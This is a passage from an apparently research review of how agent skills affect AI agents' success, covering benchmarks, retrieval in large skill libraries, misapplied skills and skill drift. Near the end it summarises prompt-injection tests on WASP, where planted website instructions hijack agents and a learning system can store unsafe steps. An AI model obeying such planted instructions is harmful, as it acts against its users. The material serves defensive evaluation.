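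**Fit between skill and task.** Cheng and colleagues tested how the fit between skill and task affects success on the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single skill. For each task, they selected five alternatives from a collection of 37,596 public skills. A search narrowed the collection to 50 candidates, which a model read in full and ranked. The table compares success rates in percent. The last column averages the five alternatives and is calculated from the published rates.

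| Model and harness | No skill | Benchmark's skill | Public skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 36.2 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, OpenClaw | 29.0 | 44.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, OpenCode | 17.4 | 18.8 | 16.5 |

Averaged over the three rows, the benchmark's own skills raised the success rate by 10.1 points and the public ones by 4.4. How well a skill fits the task therefore seems to matter a lot, though each rate in the first two columns comes from only 69 runs. Public skills would probably help less in ordinary use, because few users have a model read 50 candidates for every task.

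A skill can match the topic of a task and still miss the difficult part. One task involved laboratory results in mixed units. The top-ranked public skill could convert medical units, but only if the agent already knew which unit each value was in, and working that out was part of the task. The second-ranked skill included reference ranges for spotting implausible values and a rule for dropping incomplete records. When Cheng and colleagues ranked the same candidates by how many of the required operations they supported, the first choice did 4.3 to 5.8 points better, which is only three or four more successes out of 69.

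**Selection of tasks.** SkillsBench rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference with and without skills, and its checklist for contributors says a task should be "significantly easier with Skills". SWE-Skills-Bench had no such filter. Suppose the shop tries its refund skill on twenty kinds of request and gains 25 points on eight of them and nothing on the other twelve. If it drops those twelve, it will report a gain of 25 points instead of the average of 10 over all twenty. SkillsBench's filter is probably one of the main reasons the two benchmarks disagree, and it would explain why even the software tasks in SkillsBench gained so much.

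SWE-Skills-Bench may have the opposite bias. The model that wrote the requirements had just read the skill, so a detailed requirement could give some of the skill's knowledge to the agent meant to work without it.

The SkillsBench average is therefore more relevant to a company that has an expert write a skill for a task its agent keeps failing. A programmer who installs a popular skill because it covers the right topic should expect a result closer to the SWE-Skills-Bench average.

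### Whether SkillsBench skills give away the answers

More seriously, Evaluating Evals' *SkillsBench Review*, which examined the February version, reports that in every case the reviewers checked, the person who submitted the task had also submitted its skill. One task asks how hedge funds' holdings changed between the second and third quarters of 2025, and its skill includes a script for comparing holdings "from 2025-q2 to 2025-q3". The reviewers say the skill doesn't contain the answer but is clearly fitted to that one task.

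Li and colleagues have controls against this. Contributors must draw on public skills or earlier experience, and the skills must cover a class of tasks. An automated check rejects skills that contain a task's file names, constants, solution commands or expected outputs, and at least one maintainer reviews each submission. But the rules also forbid values taken from the task's description, and the two quarters look like such values, so the controls evidently missed at least one such detail.

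The hedge-fund task has one of the ten largest gains in the current version, with its pass rate rising from zero to 68.5%. Li and colleagues studied those ten tasks and found that successful skills often specified the exact file format or mathematical property that the test checks. This may be legitimate expertise, since a professional also needs to know the required format, but it also means that some of the gain comes from meeting the test's demands and may not carry over to other tasks.

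The ten tasks with the largest gains improved by 67 points on average, which accounts for 7.7 of the benchmark's 16.6-point gain. Without them, the other 77 tasks still gained about 10 points on average. Excluding all ten is a strict correction, since many of their gains may be genuine. The public skills in Cheng and colleagues' study, which weren't written for these tasks, also raised success with two of the three models.

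### Whether any text of the same length would do

A skill adds text to an agent's context, and the extra text might change the agent's behavior regardless of its content. SkillsBench has no control for this, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A good control would give the agent irrelevant text of the same length.

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) compared model-written skills with guidance on office supplies, laid out like a skill. Agents passed 68.3% of data-science tasks with no added text, 67.5% with the model-written skills and 66.9% with the office-supply text, so neither addition helped. In *SkillCenter* (2026), skills that agents found by keyword search never beat irrelevant skills of the same length. The right skill made a decisive difference only when the model lacked the knowledge it contained.

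The control text has to be irrelevant to the skill. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) compared a skill for Associated Press style with general advice on news writing that left out the specific rules. The general advice made Claude Haiku write sums of money in the agency's style in 10 of 26 cases where it had never done so before. Presumably the model had already learned the style, and the advice prompted it to use the style.

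*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) may be the best evidence that content matters more than length. Six models rewrote expert skills thirty times, with a target length and instructions to fix problems, but without any test results. Each model then worked with its own rewritten skills. The rewritten text was still about the right subject, but the average pass rate on SkillsBench tasks fell from 40.2% with the original skills to 25.7%. Accuracy on a set of logic questions fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as with no skill.

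To find out what the rewrites had removed, Guo and colleagues asked each model to write ten versions of the skill from a one-sentence description of the topic. They then divided the expert's skill into items and counted how many of the ten versions contained each item. After thirty rewrites, 84% of the items found in all ten versions survived, compared with 23% of those found in none. Restoring the lost items that the model had never written itself recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points lost on SkillsBench, while restoring the other lost items recovered 4.4.

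An expert's skill therefore seems to help mainly by supplying what the model wouldn't have written. This fits the Viper and Vitest results, and it may explain why skills that agents write for themselves help so little. In the refund skill, "check the policy before paying" may help less than the shop's own rule about vouchers, unless the agent tends to forget the check.

### Results on newer models

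SkillsBench tested models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while SWE-Skills-Bench tested smaller or older ones. Of these studies, only the one by Guo and colleagues included models from autumn 2026: GPT-6.1-Sol, released in late September, and Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October.

Expert skills raised average accuracy across their six models from about 71% to 86.2% on the logic questions and from 81.1% to 89.7% on medical calculations. In these tests the model read the skill and answered in a single call, so they provide little evidence about long tasks. Guo and colleagues didn't run the agents without skills on SkillsBench, but they found that marking the items in a skill that a model wouldn't have written, and asking the agent to follow them closely, raised the pass rate by 5.7 points for GPT-6.1-Sol and 3.4 for Claude Haiku 5.5. These new models apparently still fail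 to use some helpful parts of a skill.

SkillsBench also includes two pairs of successive models in the same harness. The gain from skills grew from 16.8 points with MiniMax M2.7 to 23.3 with MiniMax M3, but shrank from 11.1 with Claude Opus 4.7 to 8.4 with Opus 4.8. These results aren't enough to tell whether skills become less useful as models improve.

### Consistency

The shop also needs to know whether the agent will handle the same request correctly every time. Researchers have measured average success far more often than this consistency. SWE-Skills-Bench ran each condition only once. SkillsBench ran each task three times in each condition but doesn't report how often all three runs succeeded.

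As with Agents A and B in the first section, the averages don't show whether consistency improved. Without skills, 31.3% of SkillsBench runs solved the task completely, so the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. With skills, the range is 11% to 48%. Because the ranges overlap, skills could have raised the average while lowering consistency, although that seems unlikely. Anyone could check this for these tasks using the run records that Li and colleagues have published.

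Agents without skills are often inconsistent. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code three times on planning and optimization tasks. Of the 32 easy tasks, the agent solved 18 at least once but only 7 all three times. Of the 34 hard tasks, it solved 11 at least once but only 1 all three times. There are no matching repeated runs with skills.

This variation also makes some findings about skills look stronger than they are. Cheng and colleagues ran each condition three times and report that on 32 of 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. But if an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task with or without the skill, two sets of three runs will differ in their number of successes 69% of the time. Across nine combinations, chance alone could easily produce both gains and losses on the same task. Their overall result is more reliable,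 since average success rose in all nine combinations, by 4.6 to 19.5 points.

*EconSkills* (2026) compared matched runs with and without a skill on 100 web tasks involving economic data, with three runs per task. The right skill raised success from 41.0% to 49.3%. With it, 46 failures became successes and 21 successes became failures, though some of those 21 would probably have failed on a second attempt even without the skill. When agents were instead given a raw record of a relevant earlier run, success dropped to 7.0%, and many runs ended early. This supports the claim in Premise 5 that skills are more reliable than memory, but the comparison used only a crude kind of memory, and the two prompts also differed in length and layout.

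*Skill Roulette* (2026) also repeats trials, but it measures whether an agent opens a skill, not whether it finishes the task. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) ran each agent five times per task with skills that agent had created. Its own agent's scores varied between runs on 13 of 47 tasks, the fewest of the agents compared, but each agent was tested on a different set of tasks and none ran without skills.

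The strongest results for consistency come from skills that run as code. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 5, 42 questions to translate into database queries, three times each. Reasoning freely, the models got 76% to 86% of the questions right all three times. Scripts that filled in a fixed query template did so for every question. Weber and Taneja work for a company and were testing their own method, on questions that closely followed the templates. They also compared scripts only with free reasoning, so the result doesn't show whether skills written as text improve consistency.

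In their data, Claude Sonnet 5 behaved much like Agent A, which always failed on the same requests. It was right in 86.5% of single runs and in all three runs on 85.7% of questions. If its errors had been spread evenly over the questions, the second figure would have been about 65%. The wording of its queries varied much more, with all three identical for only 26 of the 42 questions, but differently worded queries can return the same correct answer.

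The scripts' perfect record held only for questions they could recognize. When Weber and Taneja reworded 40 questions, the original scripts accepted none of them because they looked for exact phrases. With a small model choosing the script and filling in the details, the system accepted 39 and answered 38 correctly. In the one mistake, the question asked about "product-category support tickets", and the model filled in "product-category" where the database used "product", so the system reported zero tickets instead of 19. The script will repeat this mistake whenever it gets the same input.

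## Finding the right skill in a large library

Most of the experiments so far gave the agent a few skills hand-picked for the task. A shop that keeps adding skills will eventually have separate ones for refunds, gift returns and exchanges, and several that its staff have forgotten. The SKILL.md format doesn't limit the number of skills, so a library can grow indefinitely, as a memory store can. It should grow more slowly than a memory store because each skill covers a class of tasks, but public collections already contain tens of thousands of skills.

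Even with progressive disclosure, a skill library can grow too large to list in context. At 50 to 100 tokens per entry, a catalog of 34,000 skills would take up 1.7 to 3.4 million tokens. An agent with a library that large has to search it, much as it would search a memory.

### Four steps that can fail

Suppose the shop has 300 skills and a woman wants to return the coffee machine her brother bought. For the library to help, a search has to return the gift-return skill, and the agent has to decide that the request calls for a skill, choose that one over the ordinary refund skill, and follow it. If each of these four steps works 90% of the time and the steps are independent, the agent uses the right skill properly in about 66% (0.9⁴) of such requests.

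The other 34% aren't all failures, because an agent that opens no skill works as it would without a library. Let *a* be the share of requests in which the agent uses the right skill, and let *p*₁ and *p*₀ be its success rates with and without that skill. Its overall success rate is then

*a* × *p*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *p*₀

With *p*₁ = 80%, *p*₀ = 50% and *a* = 66%, the formula gives about 70%, so errors across four fairly reliable steps reduce a 30-point gain to 20 points. The formula assumes that a wrong skill does no harm, but in this example it could, because the ordinary refund skill would send the money to the brother.

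### Searching 34,198 public skills

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, made these steps harder one at a time. They collected 34,198 skills from public software projects and ran agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks, three times per task in each setting. In the easiest setting, they told the agent to load all the skills that came with the task. In the next, they let it choose whether to load them. In the third, they added skills that a search of the collection had returned for the task, for a total of five. In the two hardest settings, the agent had to search the collection for five skills itself, and the collection included the task's own skills in only one of the two.

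The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded. Liu and colleagues plot Kimi's result with distractors without stating the number.

| Setting | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own skills, agent must load them | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Own skills, agent chooses | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Own skills and distractors | 43.5 | – | 33.7 |
| Search, own skills in the collection | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
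| Search, own skills not in the collection | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

Skills raised Claude's score by at most 20 points. Claude kept about 80% of that gain when it chose which skills to use, 40% when the choices included distractors, less than 25% when it had to search for skills, and 15% when the skills made for the task were missing.

The loss from distractors is surprisingly large, given that the agent had at most four extra skills to consider. Claude opened all of a task's own skills in 49% of runs without distractors and in 31% with them. The distractors probably looked useful, since a search for the task had returned them. Qwen did slightly better with distractors than without, so the effect may not hold for every model.

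Search also misses many of the skills written for a task. Liu and colleagues tested several search methods with Claude and measured what share of those skills appeared in the first five results. A single query based on the task description found 47.0%. When the agent could read the results and try new queries, it found 63.1% by searching for similar meanings but only 26.6% by keywords. The best method combined both kinds of search and also covered the skills' full text. It found 65.5%, which still left out about a third of the skills.

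Finding and opening a skill doesn't guarantee that it will help. When loading was optional, Kimi opened at least one skill in 86% of runs, compared with 62% for Claude. Forcing Kimi to load every skill made no difference to its success, so its difficulty seems to have been using them. Qwen gained almost ten points from forced loading, so choosing skills was an obstacle for that model.

When the task's own skills were missing from the collection, Claude opened a skill in only 16% of runs. Its three-point advantage over having no skills is about eight of 252 runs. Kimi and Qwen fell about five and two runs below their baselines, respectively. Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant skills misled these weaker models, but differences this small could be due to chance. The evidence is much clearer that most of the gain from skills disappeared.

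Part of the decline reflects how closely SkillsBench's skills fit its tasks. Liu and colleagues point to a task about floods whose three skills together supply the data source, the function to call and code for counting flood days, so any agent would do worse without them.

### Adapting what the search finds

Before its final attempt at a task, an agent can also rewrite the skills it has retrieved. In Liu and colleagues' method, the agent reads all the retrieved skills, makes a practice attempt, and judges the result without access to the real test. It then writes new skills that keep what worked, correct what was wrong and combine useful parts of different skills. Finally, it starts the task afresh with the new skills available.

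They tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 tasks come without skills. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | No skills | Retrieved skills | Retrieved and adapted skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.7 | 61.4 | 65.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.6 | 50.6 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7 | 44.2 | 49.1 |

In one task, the agent had to split a neural network across several processors. It retrieved two relevant skills but opened only one, which explained how to divide the network but not how to train it across processors. The program it wrote failed with more than one processor. After a practice attempt, the agent combined the two skills into one, and the program passed every test.

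The agents with adapted skills had already practiced on the same task, so a fair comparison would also give the agents without skills a practice attempt. But practice alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because it should have helped whether or not the collection included the task's own skills. On SkillsBench, adaptation raised Claude's success from 40.1% to 48.2% with those skills in the collection, but left it almost unchanged, at 37.9%, without them.

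Liu and colleagues conclude that adaptation makes useful skills more effective but can't make up for missing ones. A language model rated how well the retrieved skills covered each task, from 1 to 5. Claude's average rating was 4.0 in the two settings where adaptation worked well and 3.5 in the one where it didn't. But good coverage was not always enough. Kimi's success rate fell from 33.5% to 26.7% with adaptation even though the collection included the task's own skills, perhaps because Kimi misjudged which of them had helped.

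### How many skills are too many

An early estimate put the limit at a few dozen. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024, a list of invented skills and asked which one fit a request. Accuracy stayed above 90% with up to 20 skills, declined steadily beyond 30 and was about 20% at 200. Li fitted the curve

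accuracy ≈ *α* / (1 + (*N*/*κ*)ᵞ)

where *N* is the number of skills, *α* the accuracy with a small library, *κ* the size at which accuracy has halved, and *γ* the steepness of the decline. The halfway size *κ* was 92 skills for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o.

The fitted curve falls gradually, although Li calls this a phase transition. With the values for GPT-4o-mini, the curve gives an accuracy of about 90% at 20 skills, 85% at 30, 72% at 50, 45% at 100 and 20% at 200.

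Similarity between skills may account for much of the decline. With 20 clearly different skills, both models always chose the right one. When half of the 20 closely resembled the other half, such as a skill for averaging numbers beside one for adding them, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points. Li's full library had 40 categories of five skills each. A model that always found the right category and then guessed among its five skills would be right 20% of the time, which is about the accuracy Li measured with all 200 skills.

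*SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, July 2026) tested newer models on much larger libraries of real skills, mostly from Liu and colleagues' collection. The models could list, search and read the skills before naming the ones they would use, but they didn't carry out the tasks. A selection score between 0 and 1 penalized missing a needed skill and adding an unneeded one. The table gives the approximate number of distractors at which each model's score had fallen by at least 0.1 without recovering, and the number at which the model collapsed, choosing none of the right skills in at least 80% of cases.

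| Model | First lasting drop | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27 | 6,500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 | 35,500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | None up to 50,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 195 | None up to 50,000 |

Even without collapsing, GPT-5.5 chose none of the right skills in 60% of cases with 50,000 distractors, and Claude Opus 4.7 chose none in 40%. The failure rates Zhu and colleagues report are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that the test had only about ten tasks, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

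Li found that accuracy began to decline at 30 skills. Within half a year, Zhu and colleagues found that the decline began at 27 to 195 skills for newer models, a similar or moderately larger size. The larger change is that the newer models rarely fail completely until the library reaches tens of thousands of skills. Some of that improvement may come from differences between the tests, because GPT-4o had to choose from a list and the newer models could search and read.

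Han and colleagues found a different pattern with their Skill-Use benchmark in August 2026. They gave agents in Claude Code real tasks and a library of 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills, containing the right skill and randomly chosen others. Agents opened the right skill less often with ten skills than with one, especially those using weaker models, but adding more skills after that changed little. In most failures, the agent opened no skill at all. Agents chose a wrong skill in only a few percent of runs, mostly one with a broad description, such as a software architecture skill.

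Differences between the tests could explain these results. Zhu and colleagues asked the models which skills they would use, which reminded them that skills might matter. An agent in Skill-Use has a task to finish and may never consider the library. Han and colleagues' random distractors were also easy to rule out. When Zhu and colleagues added 50 distractors, GPT-5.5's selection score was 0.84 if they were unrelated to the task and 0.59 if they were very similar to the right skill. In experiments with agent memory, too, the content of the added entries mattered more than their number.

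The harness can affect whether a model finds the right skill as much as the library does. In Han and colleagues' main test, DeepSeek V4 Pro opened the right skill in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex. GPT-5.5 opened it in 97% of runs in both harnesses.

Agents can also open skills they don't need. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that shared a skill's topic but didn't need its procedure, much like a request for a short summary of the shop's refund policy. The six models they tested behaved alike on 44 of these tasks. On the other nine, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each opened an unneeded skill seven times, although they were among the best at recognizing when a skill was needed. Making an agent more likely to open skills could therefore reduce the number it misses but increase the number it opens unnecessarily.

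### Steady success with fewer matching skills

One experiment in *Demystifying Agent Skills* seems to contradict the idea that large libraries hurt agents' performance. It gave agents working on SkillsBench pools of 5 to 100 skills, always including the ones written for the task, and recorded which skills they accessed. As the pools grew from 5 to 100 skills, the share of accessed skills that were written for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but the success rate hardly changed, going from 36.4% to 39.3%. These figures are averages for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI and GPT-5.4 in Codex.

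Part of the explanation is how the researchers measured use. The share of matching skills falls when an agent opens more skills, even if the right one is among them. An agent that opens the right skill and 29 others has a share of 3.3%. With pools of 100, the agents accessed between 54% and 74% of the skills written for their tasks. Gemini's share of matching skills was 0.7%, less than the 1% it would get by opening all 100 skills for a task with one right skill. The count may include skills that an agent only touched while scanning the folder.

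Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that opening extra skills often does little damage. They selected tasks on which skills made a large difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 16% of them with no skills and 72% with the right ones. Adding five distractors lowered its selection score from 98% to 78%, but its success rate fell only to 70%. Success rates fell more for other models, from 88% to 80% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 66% to 54% for Kimi K2.6.

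A skill written for another task can also help. For example, the shop's voucher skill might give an agent enough information to handle a gift card. *Demystifying Agent Skills* concludes that an agent doesn't always need the exact skill to succeed, and that opening that skill doesn't guarantee success.

But the skills in the pools may have contributed little at any size. The reported results include no runs without skills, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored around 36% to 39% at every pool size, close to the 36.0% it scored without skills in SkillsBench itself. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different settings. If the skills weren't helping in a pool of five, adding 95 more would have lowered the agent's score very little.

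The researchers also tested how well a search by meaning could identify the right skill before the task began. It ranked one of the task's own skills first in 97.7% of pools with four or fewer random distractors, and in 84.1% of pools of 100 skills. With similar distractors, the rates were 70.5% and 53.4%, so a few similar skills lowered the rate more than nearly a hundred random ones.

The SkillsBench team found that discovery was usually not the bottleneck in their benchmark. Each task's folder contains only the skills written for that task, so an agent that looks there can hardly choose badly. Liu and colleagues' results partly agree, since forcing the agent to load the right skills added four points for Claude and none for Kimi, though it added ten for Qwen. But the finding doesn't hold in a crowded library. Adding a few plausible distractors lowered Claude's score by almost eight points,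 nearly twice the drop from letting it choose among the right skills instead of forcing it to load them.

### Making skills easier to find

One remedy is a hierarchy, in which the model first chooses a group and then a skill within it. In Li's test with 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to between 83% and 85%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%.

Those gains may be hard to reproduce in a real library. Li built each group from three near-synonyms, such as "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", and counted only one as correct. A model that chose "Compute Total" would be marked wrong but could still add the numbers correctly. The shop's skills also don't divide into groups so neatly. Gift returns could belong under returns or gifts, and an agent that chooses the wrong group won't see the skill.

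A library can also store a dependency graph, which records the other skills that each skill needs, so that finding one leads the agent to the rest. This might have helped Claude in the roughly 13% of runs where it opened only some of a task's own skills. Cheng and colleagues' map of intermediate files contained similar information, but their agents already had the right skills, so the map helped them coordinate skills rather than find them.

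Better descriptions seem to be the simplest way to help agents find the right skill, and many skills need them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, ran 31 automatic checks on 138,133 public skill files and found at least one defect in 91.8%. Many defects were cosmetic, such as repeating the skill's name as a heading, which 44.3% of the files did. But 67.0% of the files had a defect in the information an agent uses to choose a skill, and 52.3% had a description with no guidance on when to use the skill. The checks mostly look for text patterns, and Zhang and colleagues didn't review a sample by hand to see how often the checks were wrong.

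The growth of libraries may make this worse. Files marked as AI-generated averaged 3.2 defects, compared with 2.3 for the rest. Safety defects, such as an exposed password or an unguarded command to delete files, appeared in 18.9% of the marked files and 8.2% of the rest. Zhang and colleagues caution that the marked files aren't a random sample of what AI systems write.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether poor descriptions make skills harder to find by running a keyword search over 20,000 skills. The search ranked the intended skill first 88.5% of the time when its description had no defect and 82.6% when it had one. These rates are inflated because the queries came from the skills' own metadata. With queries based only on file and folder names, the rates fell to 26.7% and 24.3%. A typical defect therefore had a modest effect, at least on keyword search. A model that reads the descriptions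 might be less affected.

Abstract names can also make skills hard to find. Han and colleagues found that giving agents the full text from the start helped most with skills that had such names, like "tdd" for test-driven development. The agents probably hadn't recognized from the name that the skill was relevant.

GPT-4o-mini fixed 58.4% of these defects in 200 faulty skills and introduced about one new defect for every 17 skills. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether agents chose the repaired skills more often or completed more tasks. In a related test by Liu and colleagues, a model improved each retrieved skill without knowing the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised Claude's success rate by 1.9 points and Qwen's by 0.7, much less than adapting the skills to the task did.

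General tidying doesn't necessarily help an agent tell similar skills apart. Li recommends merging overlapping skills or writing descriptions that emphasize what is unique to each. The shop could merge its gift-return skill with the ordinary refund skill, or describe the gift-return skill as "use when the person returning the item did not pay for it".

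## When a skill is itself too rigid

Under Premise 5, a skill library makes an agent more adaptable than a workflow, because the agent can decide whether a skill fits the request. But the shop will always get requests that nobody wrote a skill for. If the agent runs the nearest skill anyway, it makes the same mistake as the workflow.

An agent may use a skill where it doesn't apply. For example, if it uses the ordinary refund skill for the woman with the coffee machine, it carries out the four steps correctly but wrongly sends the money to her brother.

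An agent may also follow a skill mechanically when only part of it applies. Suppose a customer bought three mugs for the price of two and returns one. The steps for checking the policy and recording the return still apply, but if the agent follows an instruction to refund the listed price, she gets back half of what she paid even though she returned only a third of the mugs.

A skill may also be out of date. If the shop has moved its vouchers to a new system, the old script fails with an error the agent can see. But if the shop has shortened its return period, the agent sees no error and grants refunds it should refuse.

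Workflows can fail in all of these ways too, but an agent using a skill has a chance to notice the problem. Premise 5 therefore depends on how often agents notice it.

### How skills mislead agents

*Demystifying Agent Skills* used a language model to label the runs. According to those labels, the agent misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10.0% of runs with skills, about a quarter of the failures, and in 0.4% of runs with workflow memory. Often the guidance was plausible, but the agent applied it mechanically, missed a condition or relied on an assumption that no longer held.

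The gap between 10.0% and 0.4% exaggerates the difference. The label mentions skills by name, so the model is unlikely to assign it to a run with workflow memory, whatever the agent did with that memory. The label also covers cases where the agent ignored a skill, which isn't rigidity. A fairer comparison uses the broader category, which also includes timeouts and limits on the model's abilities. That category accounts for 14.8% of runs with skills, 11.0% with workflow memory and 3.6% with neither.

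The clearest harm in SWE-Skills-Bench came from asyncio-patterns, a skill for a Python library that lets a program do other work while it waits. Han and colleagues found that it lowered the share of checks passed from 83.2% to 66.2%. Scores fell on eight of the ten requirements and by similar amounts in all four combinations of agent and model. In the paper's abstract, they say that templates in harmful skills override the task's explicit instructions, but in the discussion they attribute this loss to broad guidance that matched the tasks poorly.

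The template problem appears in a different skill, github-actions-templates. One task was to add four files to a folder called "ci". The skill contained a template for almost this kind of file, but the template's first line gave a different folder. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied that folder name along with the rest of the template, and 14 of 16 checks failed because the files were in the wrong place. Without the skill, it had passed all 16. The same thing happened on two other requirements, and the three together account for the skill's entire 22.8-point loss with that model.

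Han and colleagues see misplaced files as a recurring sign of a harmful skill. In 118 pairs of runs, the run with the skill scored at least 50 points lower than the run without it. In 39 of these pairs, the run with the skill put its output in the wrong place or produced none. The run without the skill never did, which is unsurprising because the pairs were chosen for its much higher score. Large gains were about as common as large losses, with another 122 pairs improving by at least 50 points with the skill.

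In SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks had lower pass rates with skills. Li and colleagues compared runs with and without skills on such tasks and found three patterns. The table gives the losses in percentage points.

| What went wrong | Tasks and losses | Advice to skill authors |
|---|---|---|
| A heavy procedure crowded out a simpler solution | Cruise control (5.6), another control task (5.6), camera motion (1.9) | Mark optional steps and provide a fast path |
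| A generic recipe displaced a better approach that the agent would have used by default | Exam scheduling (7.4), economic trends (5.6), translating Python to Scala (1.9) | State when the skill applies |
| The skill required a solver or framework that the agent couldn't debug | Intrusion detection (7.4), clouds on Mars (5.6), a security fix (3.7) | Add checks and fallbacks for debugging |

A refund skill could cause the first problem by requiring photographs, a supplier's report and a manager's signature for a broken five-dollar mug. It could cause the second by making the agent search the order history when the customer has already provided a receipt. It could cause the third by requiring an accounting program whose error messages the agent can't interpret.

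Li and colleagues trace all three patterns to the skill giving a single "correct" procedure without stating its limits or offering a simple fallback. An expert may well use that procedure, but the agent needs to know when it isn't worth the effort.

The losses are small. Each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so a 7.4-point loss is a difference of four runs, which could easily be chance. The patterns are better evidence of how skills can hurt than of how often they do. SkillsBench rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so skills probably do harm more often in ordinary use than in the benchmark.

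### Stated limits and fallback paths

Li and colleagues propose that the header of a SKILL.md file also list the procedure's expected cost, the limits of its use, and a lightweight alternative. They haven't tested this.

Stating when a skill applies is probably not enough to make agents use it correctly. The skill template in *Demystifying Agent Skills* had sections on when to use the skill, its preconditions, failures to avoid and how to respond to a failure. Agents still misapplied or ignored the resulting skills in 10.0% of runs. The researchers didn't test skills without these sections, so the sections may have prevented other mistakes.

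The template also had no section on when not to use the skill. If the source runs showed several approaches, the distilling model had to pick the most reliable one, so an agent that got stuck would probably find no alternative in the skill. Li and colleagues blame this same design for the losses in SkillsBench.

Fallback paths have better evidence behind them. In El Hattami and colleagues' SKILL.nb, an agent switches to written instructions when its code fails a check, and this kept old skills usable after a website changed. But this kind of fallback starts only when a check fails. The gift return passes every check in the ordinary refund skill, so it would never trigger the fallback.

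### Learning a skill's limits from experience

An agent might also learn a skill's limits from its own runs. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHarness*, developed a system of this kind for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each skill describes a strategy and includes three kinds of information about its limits:

- ways of doing the task that have worked, each with a sign that shows when it is finished
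- lessons from failed attempts
- guards, which are conditions that must hold before the agent uses the skill

The strategy is linked to small code templates for single operations, such as clicking a button. Before each step, a planning model checks whether the guards hold on the current screen. If they don't, it sets the templates aside and the agent works out the step without them. The system also stops using a template after it fails several times in a row for the same purpose.

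A refund skill could acquire a guard requiring that the person asking for the money be the person who paid. But the system derives guards from violations of a written safety policy, so someone would first need to write a rule about who may receive a refund.

Chen and colleagues tested SkillHarness on WASP, a benchmark in which websites contain planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. The agent completed 79.8% of tasks with SkillHarness and 57.1% with no skills. The table shows the results of removing parts of the system.

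| Version | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79.8% | 1.2% |
| No learned limits | 76.2% | 10.8% |
| No updates to skills | 77.4% | 0.0% |
| No code templates | 79.8% | 1.2% |

The learned limits mainly made the agent safer. Judging from the percentages, the agent completed only about three fewer of the 84 tasks without them, too small a difference to show that they help an agent finish its work. Removing the code templates changed neither figure, so the most rigid part of the skills had no measurable effect on this test.

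ASI, which has no such limits, learns code skills only from successful runs. In a separate test on WASP, agents completed 56.4% of tasks without skills and 50.0% with ASI, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 20.0% to 67.5%. A run can succeed even if it includes an unsafe step, and ASI may then store that step as part of the skill.

Chen and colleagues also changed the interfaces of some simulated apps, for example by adding pop-ups and misleading descriptions. SkillHarness's templates then achieved their intended effect more often than the code skills of SkillWeaver, another system that learns by practicing on tasks it sets itself. Without the changes, the two did about equally well. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because SkillHarness's templates cover smaller operations and may be easier to complete.

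Learned limits still depend on what the agent has experienced. Chen and colleagues found that unfamiliar attacks could get past them. Similarly, an agent that has seen only gift returns go wrong may have no reason to stop at the three-for-two offer.

### How skills go out of date

Jiang and colleagues point out that a correct skill can start to fail without anyone editing it when the tools, data formats or procedures around it change. They found that current systems rarely check for such changes in advance, and warn that an attacker could exploit this by changing a skill's surroundings instead of the skill.

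*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies eight types of change, including moved web addresses, new software versions, changed data formats and new login methods. Checking everything a skill mentions produces many false alarms. The refund skill, for example, might include the payment service's address both in its script and in a note about where the author found the documentation. If the address stops working, only the script needs fixing.

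The SkillGuard system has a language model decide which mentions the procedure depends on before checking them. It raised no false alarms on 599 cases in which nothing important had changed. Automatic checks that didn't distinguish between mentions in this way had a false alarm rate of 40%. With the best of five models, SkillGuard found 76% of known changes.

Knowing exactly what has changed also makes repair much easier. One round of repair succeeded 10% of the time when Fan and colleagues told a model only that a skill was out of date, and 78% of the time when they identified the broken assumption. Much of this difference is expected, because for simple changes the test checked whether the new value had replaced the old one, and the more specific instructions could include both values.

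SkillGuard can also check skills against live sources, such as public software registries. Fan and colleagues estimate that at least 86% of the alarms it raised on 49 real skills were correct. But the shop's return period isn't in any public registry, so the shop would have to connect the check to its own policy document to detect a wrong period in the refund skill.

### Revising and retiring skills

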